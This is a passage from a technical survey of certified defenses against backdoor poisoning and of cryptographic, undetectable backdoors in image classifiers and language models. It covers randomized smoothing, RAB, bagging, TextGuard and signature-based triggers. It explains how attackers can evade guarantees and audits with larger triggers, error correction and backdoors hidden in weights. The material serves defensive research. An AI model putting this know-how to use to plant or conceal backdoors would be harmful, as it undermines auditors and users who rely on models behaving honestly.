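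The standard version for images comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They designed it against adversarial examples, not backdoors. To classify a picture x, the defender makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the classifier f on each copy and returns the most common answer. With unlimited copies, this gives

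g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The defender estimates p_A and p_B from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

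Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that covers changes of the stated size.

| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Size of change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
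| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A change of size 1 can turn one black pixel white or shift 100 pixels by a tenth of their range. A 10 × 10 patch that turns black pixels white has size 10, well beyond the sizes in the table.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In the last row, the classifier gets 44% of unaltered pictures right and the proof covers 12%, so the other 32% may or may not be open to attack. Tests with real attacks give an upper bound, because a better attack may exist than the ones the researchers tried.

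### The guarantee depends on size

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Suppose a trigger has several keys on separate pixels, each a change of size 0.3. The squares of the sizes add up, so n keys have a total size of 0.3√n. The guarantee therefore covers four keys, with a total size of 0.60, but not five, with a total size of 0.67.

This is the opposite of the earlier survival calculation, in which each extra key made an exact AND easier to break. The results differ because a model might combine the keys in different ways.

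The model may check each key separately and count it as present if the signal on its pixels is more than half its full strength. With σ = 0.5, each key then passes the check in 62% of noisy copies, and all five pass in only 9%. The attacker could lower this threshold, but the backdoor would then also fire more often on noisy copies of the clean picture, and p_B limits this to 10%. At that limit, the five-key trigger fires in 38% of copies and still loses the vote.

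The model could also add the five signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold lies between the totals for four and five keys, this is also an exact AND on a picture without noise. But a strong signal from one key can now make up for a weak one from another. With the threshold as low as p_B allows, the backdoor fires in 52% of noisy copies of the fully triggered picture and wins the vote. With one key missing, it fires in 42% of noisy copies and loses the vote.

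The second kind of model is the worst case in Cohen and colleagues' proof. They show that, among all classifiers with the same vote on the clean picture, the most vulnerable one simply adds up evidence in the direction of the attacker's change. Its share of correct votes after a change δ is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is 53% for the four-key trigger and 48% for the five-key trigger. They also prove that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the classifier. A defender who sees only the vote therefore can't extend the guarantee on the grounds that the trigger is conjunctive.

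### Why backdoors need more than noisy inputs

The theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If the vote on a clean picture gives a radius of 0.64, no trigger smaller than that can change the answer.

However, poisoned training data can change the vote itself by lowering p_A, which shrinks the radius, or by making the answer on the clean picture wrong. The defender also sees only the picture that arrives. If that picture already contains a trigger, a large radius just means that similar pictures get the attacker's label too.

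A guarantee against backdoors therefore has to cover changes to the training data as well as to the input. To get one, researchers treat training and prediction as a single function that takes a training set and a test image and returns a label. They add noise to the training set and the test image, train a new model on each noisy training set, and choose the label that the models predict most often.

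Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, randomized the training pictures, their labels and the test picture, keeping each pixel or label with probability 0.9 and otherwise switching it to another value. Their guarantee holds as long as the total number of pixels and labels the attacker changes stays within a limit, however large each change is.

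The experiment used 100 training pictures of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel either black or white, and 10,000 small networks. Certified accuracy was 36% against an attacker who changes at most two pixels or labels in total. Even the simplest backdoor with a false label needs three changes: one pixel and one label in a training picture, and the same pixel in the test picture. A trigger with two one-pixel keys needs at least five, not counting changes for any near misses.

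A model that always predicted "1" would be right about half the time, whatever the attacker did. The 36% result shows that a guarantee is possible, but it is below this baseline and so offers no useful protection. Wang and colleagues also describe the method's effectiveness as limited.

### RAB and the cost of poisoned examples

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian or uniform noise to the training pictures, so their guarantee concerns the size of the changes and not their number. If δ_i is the change to the i-th poisoned picture, the guarantee holds when

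√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_r‖²) < R.

The vote on a triggered picture is then the same as if the training pictures had never contained the trigger. This comparison removes the trigger patterns but keeps any false labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm from the labels alone.

Every poisoned picture adds to the total size, including near misses. Ten pictures with four keys of size 0.3 have a total size of 0.3 × √40, or 1.9. If the attacker also adds ten near misses for each missing key, the 40 extra pictures, with three keys each, double the total to 3.8. Training on near misses makes the trigger conjunctive, but it can also take the attack outside the guarantee.

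Weber and colleagues evaluated RAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a small subset of ImageNet called ImageNette, and a tabular spam dataset. For nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with similar training examples, they can compute the vote exactly without training many models. For neural networks, they still have to train a separate model on every noisy training set.

In a later comparison, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) applied RAB to all 13,007 MNIST training images of the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could add a perturbation of size 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

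This follows from the formula. At 0.5%, there are 65 poisoned pictures, and with the test picture the total change is √66, or about 8.1. If σ = 1 and all 10,000 models agree, the defender can claim at Rose and Oprea's confidence level that p_A is at least about 99.8%, which gives a radius of just under 3. That covers seven poisoned pictures, or 0.05% of the training set.

### Training each model on a small sample

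Rose and Oprea get a stronger guarantee by using bagging, which trains each model on a small random sample of the data. Each sample leaves out most of the poisoned pictures. They also add noise to the sampled pictures and the test picture, and sometimes to the labels.

To turn this into a guarantee, they use f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. They calculate how far an attack could shift the distribution of noisy samples, then check whether any shift within that limit could change the winner of the vote. With Gaussian noise, the shift for a sample with s poisoned pictures depends on

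√(s · ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ,

where ε_f is the largest change to a training picture and ε_te the largest change to the test picture. They then average over s, which follows a binomial distribution.

For the digits 1 and 7, each model trains on a sample of 100 pictures. If 2% of the training set is poisoned, a sample contains two poisoned pictures on average, and 13% of samples contain none. With two poisoned pictures and the test picture, the total change is √3, or about 1.7, compared with 16 for the whole training set. Rose and Oprea report a certified accuracy above 45% at this poisoning rate.

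This is a large improvement on RAB, but always answering "1" would score about 52% on this test set, so the result is more a mathematical advance than a practical protection. Against an attacker who changes training pictures and labels but not the test picture, heavier noise extended the guarantee on the same digits to 3.5% of the training set.

Near misses count as poisoned examples here too, even if their labels are correct. The prompt attack by Huang and colleagues used five times as many near misses as triggered examples, so a guarantee that only just covered the triggered examples would not cover the near misses.

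### Combining guarantees for training and testing

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) builds on differential privacy, which ensures that a method's results depend only slightly on any one training example. Training a model this way also limits how much a poisoned example can affect it. Saxena and colleagues calculate separate limits for training and for the test image, then combine them into one guarantee.

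One of their training methods splits the data into N groups and trains one model on each. Adding or deleting r examples affects at most r groups. If the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test picture, their result for two labels guarantees that the right label keeps at least the following share of the vote:

(1 − r/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ‖δ‖/σ), with α = (1 − p_A)/(1 − r/N).

The answer is safe if this share exceeds one half. The first factor treats every affected group as lost to the attacker, and the rest is Cohen and colleagues' formula for the trigger in the test picture. The table applies the full expression to 100 groups, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and keys of size 0.3 on separate pixels.

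| Keys in the trigger | Added or deleted training examples covered |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | no guarantee |

Adding keys reduces the amount of poisoned training data the guarantee can cover, while near-miss training increases the amount the attack needs. Both effects bring a conjunctive attack closer to the limit of the guarantee.

Saxena and colleagues tested the combined guarantee on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with this method and with DP-SGD. DP-SGD trains on random batches, caps each example's influence on an update, and adds noise to the result. Its guarantee weakens as training continues, because poisoned examples can affect the model again on every pass over the data.

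A guarantee also depends on its proof being correct. Saxena and colleagues found an error in a 2023 analysis of DP-SGD. The analysis assumed that a group of altered examples could influence an update no more than a single one could, but the possible influence grows with the size of the group. They derived a corrected version to compare with their own method.

### Deleting words and separating them

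For text, a defender can make many copies of the input, delete words from each at random, and take a vote among the model's predictions. Suppose the defender deletes each word independently with probability d, and the model correctly classifies 95% of the shortened copies of a clean text. If the attacker inserts n trigger words, all of them disappear from a share dⁿ of the copies, and those copies look exactly like shortened copies of the clean text.

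A defender who knows nothing about the backdoor can rely only on these copies, so a guarantee requires 0.95 · dⁿ to exceed one half. Against an exact AND, deleting any one key disables the trigger, so the right label wins when 0.95 · (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) exceeds one half. The table gives the share of words the defender must delete in each case.

| Trigger words | To guarantee the answer | To defeat an exact AND |
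|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 81% | 22% |
| 10 | 94% | 7% |

The two columns start at the same value and move in opposite directions as keys are added. An exact AND trigger becomes easier to defeat, but a guarantee becomes harder to obtain because it must also cover triggers that work with any one of the keys.

The guarantee column is also optimistic, because deleting 94% of a 20-word review leaves about one word, and no classifier would be right 95% of the time from one word. Models that write text tolerate even less deletion, as the earlier word-dropping tests on masked diffusion models showed.

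Random changes to characters are more likely to damage long keys than short ones. If each character changes with probability 0.05, an eight-letter word stays intact 66% of the time, and three such words all stay intact 29% of the time. But the experiments with fragments of "BadMagic" suggest that a damaged key may still work.

TextGuard, which Pei and colleagues proposed in 2024, separates words instead of deleting them. It sorts the words of each text into groups, trains one classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote. If the defender assigns words at random to nine groups, all three keys of a conjunctive trigger land in the same group with probability 1/81. Otherwise, no classifier receives the full trigger.

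A classifier given only one key can still learn to respond to it, because the key appears in the poisoned training texts. Near misses make this harder. Suppose the trigger has three keys and, for each key, the attacker includes as many near misses lacking only that key as fully triggered texts. Only a third of the altered texts containing a given key are then fully triggered. Near misses teach an ordinary model to require every key, but here they would weaken the link between each key and the attacker's label.

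The worst-case guarantee does not account for this advantage. If all nine classifiers vote for the right label, the attacker must change five votes to win, so the guarantee covers four trigger words, each of which might be in a different group. A three-key trigger counts as three of those four changed votes, even if separating the keys has stopped it from changing any. This calculation assumes that the poisoned texts have correct labels, since a false label would reach every group.

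### Larger triggers and backdoors trained with noise

The easiest way around a guarantee is to use a larger trigger. Rose and Oprea found on MNIST that limiting the change to each poisoned training picture to a size of 1 made the guarantee much stronger than setting no limit, but a limit of 2 made almost no difference. Turning four black pixels white is a change of size 2. Their experiments did not alter the test pictures, and a trigger there would use up more of the change that the guarantee allows.

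An attacker who supplies the whole model can also train the backdoor on noisy pictures, so that its label wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier with two labels doesn't change any of its answers. A backdoor that adds up the signals from its keys should therefore survive smoothing much better than one that checks each key separately, and training on noisy triggered pictures would plausibly push the model toward adding them up. The attacker can keep the conjunction, because a backdoor that adds up the signals can still require every key.

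The defender's own training may also help the trigger survive noise. Smoothing needs a classifier that performs well on noisy pictures, so defenders usually train with noise. If the training data are poisoned, this also trains the model to recognize the trigger under noise. The guarantees that cover training data account for this, but Cohen and colleagues' radius for the test picture doesn't.

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. According to Rose and Oprea, once the noise needed to hide a change also hides the picture, random sampling alone works better than adding noise to the training pictures. Noise on labels is especially harmful because each example has many pixels but only one label. Label noise improved the guarantee only on the two of their datasets that had only two classes.

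The guarantees for training data also require a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Training that many models is feasible for small image classifiers, but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

Defenses that sample or add noise to the training data also require the defender to train the model. A company that downloads a finished model doesn't have that data, so it can only add noise to the inputs and take a majority vote over the model's predictions. An attacker who supplied the model can measure the vote's certified radius in advance and choose a trigger that exceeds it.

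## Cryptographic triggers

An attacker who supplies the whole model can write a condition into it that ordinary training would never produce. In the extreme case, the model runs a cryptographic check on its input, and only someone with a secret can write an input that passes. This check is a conjunctive trigger of very high order, because hundreds or thousands of bits must all be correct.

### Triggers that only the attacker can write

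The check relies on digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. The signer generates a private signing key and a public verification key. These keys are long numbers, unrelated to the keys of a trigger. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the verification key can confirm that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message would take an unrealistic amount of computation, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

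Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, build a backdoor from this. They read each input as a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space s for a signature. If h is the original classifier, with answers 1 and −1, the backdoored one returns

(−1)^y if s is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, s) otherwise.

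Their example is a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The seller can hide a signature in unimportant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and so get any loan approved. With a signature of n bits, the seller changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this method works on any existing classifier without fine-tuning.

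The conjunction is easier to see in a simpler version without signatures. This version divides the input's values into n groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. The trigger fires if all n results match a secret pattern. With 256 groups, an input passes by accident with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, yet the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one value per group. However, anyone who finds the pattern in the network can use it too. A signature check prevents this and is still a conjunction, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite it as many small checks on a few bits each, followed by a "giant AND".

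### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one produced by honest training. Suppose a test outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The difference

|Pr(test outputs 1 on an honest model) − Pr(test outputs 1 on a backdoored model)|

must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial as the security parameter n grows. Here n is roughly the length of the signature, and an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Black-box undetectability covers tests that only send inputs and read answers. White-box undetectability also covers tests that read every weight.

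The main theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. In the proof, the original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging a signature.

An auditor therefore learns nothing about the backdoor from querying the model, however cleverly they choose the inputs. A signature with one wrong bit produces the same output as no signature, so the auditor can't find the trigger by gradually improving a guess. Learned backdoors, by contrast, often activate when only part of their trigger is present.

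Even with the weights, an auditor can't construct a trigger, because the verification key inside the network can't be used to sign. The theorem doesn't rule out an auditor noticing that the network contains a signature check. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning people who see triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones.

The theorem assumes the auditor has no triggered input. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the operator has an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Changing one bit of the signature restores the ordinary answer, so an instability test could flag that input, even though no amount of earlier querying would have exposed the backdoor. A stability test such as STRIP would miss it, as it misses other fragile triggers. Both predictions follow from the construction, not from experiments.

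### Random bit flips and error correction

An undetectable trigger can be very easy to break. Suppose a trigger check requires 256 exact bits and the operator flips each input bit independently with probability 0.01. All 256 bits remain unchanged with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 7.6%.

This figure is too high for a signature, because a signature is valid only for the exact message the attacker signed. If the message and signature together fill 3,072 bits, the probability that every bit survives is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker who expected noise would sign only a small part of the input.

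The attacker can also add error correction, which Goldwasser and colleagues mention as a way to make the signature backdoor less brittle. The simplest code repeats each bit several times and takes a majority vote before the check. The table shows how often all 256 decoded bits are right.

| Copies of each bit | Bits used | Survival, 1% flipped | Survival, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 7.6% | about 0% |
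| 3 | 768 | 93% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1,280 | 99.7% | 11% |
| 9 | 2,304 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The trigger is still an exact AND of 256 keys, but each key now tolerates some damage. Better error-correcting codes need fewer extra bits than repetition. The extra bits require a larger change to the input, which is easier to notice and needs more unimportant digits to hide in.

This kind of code corrects flipped bits that stay in their places, but it doesn't help if the operator rewrites the field that holds them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax-screening model whose trigger depends on whether an address says "133 East 64th Street" or "133 E 64th St." An operator who converted all addresses to one standard form would erase that signal without knowing it was there.

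Redundancy can protect the model as well as the trigger. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues combine three copies of a network by majority vote, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change to it, so it leaves this network unchanged. A backdoor can therefore survive further training but still fail when one bit of the input changes.

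### Averaging the answer over noise

The same paper proposes a defense for use at evaluation time. It works like randomized smoothing, but averages the model's outputs, which lie between −1 and 1, instead of taking a vote. If H is the averaged model and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then for any two inputs

|H(x) − H(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for any model, including one that an attacker designed. A second bound limits the increase in average error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L measures how steeply the true answer can change between inputs. This bound also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over some region.

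Under the paper's formula, an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% probability requires about 1,060 noisy copies, and one within 0.01 requires about 106,000.

The guarantee requires far more noise than breaking an exact check does. To ensure that a trigger of size r moves the output by at most ¼, σ must be about 15r. A signature that flips 257 bits has a size of about 16, so σ must be nearly 250 on values that are either 0 or 1. With 3,072 input values, the second bound then keeps the added error below 0.1 only if the true answer is almost the same for every input. The guarantee is therefore useless against this trigger, even though flipping 1% of the bits would usually disable the trigger.

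Another limit, which Goldwasser and colleagues stress, is that the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is. As with randomized smoothing, an attacker can evade the defense by using a larger trigger, and adding more noise reduces accuracy.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, because the weights themselves must look honest. The 2022 paper achieves it for random Fourier features, a method that turns an input x into many features of the form cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), with random g and b, and then trains a simple linear classifier on them. The attacker follows the method exactly except when choosing the vectors g. These look like ordinary Gaussian noise, but the product of each one with a secret vector v is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding v to any input therefore shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-periods:

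cos(2π(⟨g, x + v⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Every feature changes sign, so the model's answer does too. Distinguishing these vectors from honestly generated ones would require solving lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

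This backdoor has no check that noise could break. The formula holds for every x, including an input with added noise, so a vote over noisy copies of the triggered input should give the opposite of the vote on the clean input. Averaging weakens the normal and flipped answers equally, so noise would stop the backdoor only if it left the classifier undecided. But anyone who has a clean input and its triggered version can steal the trigger v by subtracting the first from the second.

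Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first of these backdoors with standard numerical software, so the attack needs no specialized tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but a few such results are weak evidence that every efficient test would fail. That broader claim still depends on the lattice assumption, and they did not implement the argument connecting it to that assumption.

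Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an efficient attacker can do better against the random-features model without knowing v, so the secret gives its owner no special power there. Their own construction does give the owner special power, and it covers deep networks whose first layer is fixed and random and shrinks the input. Even unlimited computing power gives a detector only a small advantage. However, their secret vector has a different effect. Adding it changes the input a lot while leaving the output almost the same.

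*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the weights of the final layers and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three kinds of network. Across all the experiments, three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model with similar noise added, so it doesn't apply if the victim can obtain the original weights. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on neutralizing backdoors without identifying them.

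In 2024, Draguns and colleagues described "unelicitable" backdoors for language models, which a defender can't find an input to set off even after reading all the weights. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues compile cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. If those operations test exact text, changing that text should break the trigger just as it breaks a signature, unless the attacker adds error correction. This prediction is inferred from the design, not measured.

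A 2024 method by Kalavasis and colleagues hides backdoors in neural networks and language models with obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals no more than running it would. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical and note that the honest models used for comparison must also contain obfuscated programs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

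*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* aims to remove backdoors whether or not anyone has detected them. The method comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps is a random problem, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

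Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To answer a possibly triggered input x*, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random point from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.
2. Draw a second point on the line through x* and the first point, in such a way that it too, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input.
3. Ask the model for its answers at both points, and extend the straight line through those answers back to x*.
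4. Repeat many times and return the median.

If the two points lie at distances r and r′ from x*, in the same direction, the estimate is

y* = (r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′)) / (r′ − r).

The model never receives x*, so the number of keys in the trigger makes no difference. The attacker could corrupt the answers at a few random points, but corrupting most of them would make the model visibly inaccurate. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries points close to x*, and an attacker can corrupt that entire neighborhood.

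The drawback is a larger error. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random points lie about equally far from x*, so r and r′ are almost equal and the formula divides by a small number. At distances of 0.98 and 0.99, errors of 0.001 in the model's two answers can become an error of almost 0.2 in the estimate. To guarantee an answer within δ for inputs with n values, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples. Learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n.

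If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version uses some labeled examples to reduce the growth in error from about n to n^0.9. When n is 1,000, that is a drop from 1,000 to about 500, ignoring constants. The refined version also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer in a chosen direction.

For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the model's outputs. The error can then grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ. With n = 100 inputs and degree k = 3, this factor is about 700 million before constants, so the model would have to be almost perfect on ordinary inputs.

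A third method produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. It applies when inputs are strings of bits and the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a sum of parities that each have a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input bits are Fourier-heavy. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean labeled examples. The defender takes only the list of parities from the suspect model, and can find all of them if that model is accurate.

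All three methods make assumptions about the true answers and the distribution of inputs, which these theorems take to be uniform. Nobody would expect the correct labels of photographs or the best replies to prompts to be linear in the input. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to effective defenses for real models. They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution.

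These methods disrupt a backdoor without revealing it. An operator could also query the model on x* directly and compare the two answers. A large difference would be suspicious wherever the assumptions hold.

### Backdoors learned from data

Khilar notes that the undetectability theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve the same undetectability, at least when the secret condition enters training only through the labels. Training that installs a condition from labeled examples has learned that condition, so a defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and recover it. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails.

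To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One trigger fired when the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggering lists from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. The other trigger multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products modulo 1,024 and fired if the result was at least 512. The accuracy of both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed near 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples without learning the rule.

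Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the second result shows only that ordinary training can't learn this kind of rule. That limit still matters for an attacker who relies on ordinary training.

Kaneko also tested AND triggers of one to ten strings, with partial triggers among the normal examples. The attacker needed more examples as the number of strings grew, and a defender who already had correctly labeled examples of the trigger needed about as many as the attacker. When the defender had to find candidate triggers with an existing search method, they needed no extra examples for up to two strings and about three times as many for three to eight. With nine strings, some attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding, and with ten, most did. Extra strings therefore give a poisoned backdoor some practical protection against reconstruction, but they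 don't make it cryptographically secure.

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, manipulates the randomness of training or designs the training inputs around a secret. It also doesn't predict whether a learned trigger will survive paraphrasing or noise, because it concerns reconstructing the trigger.
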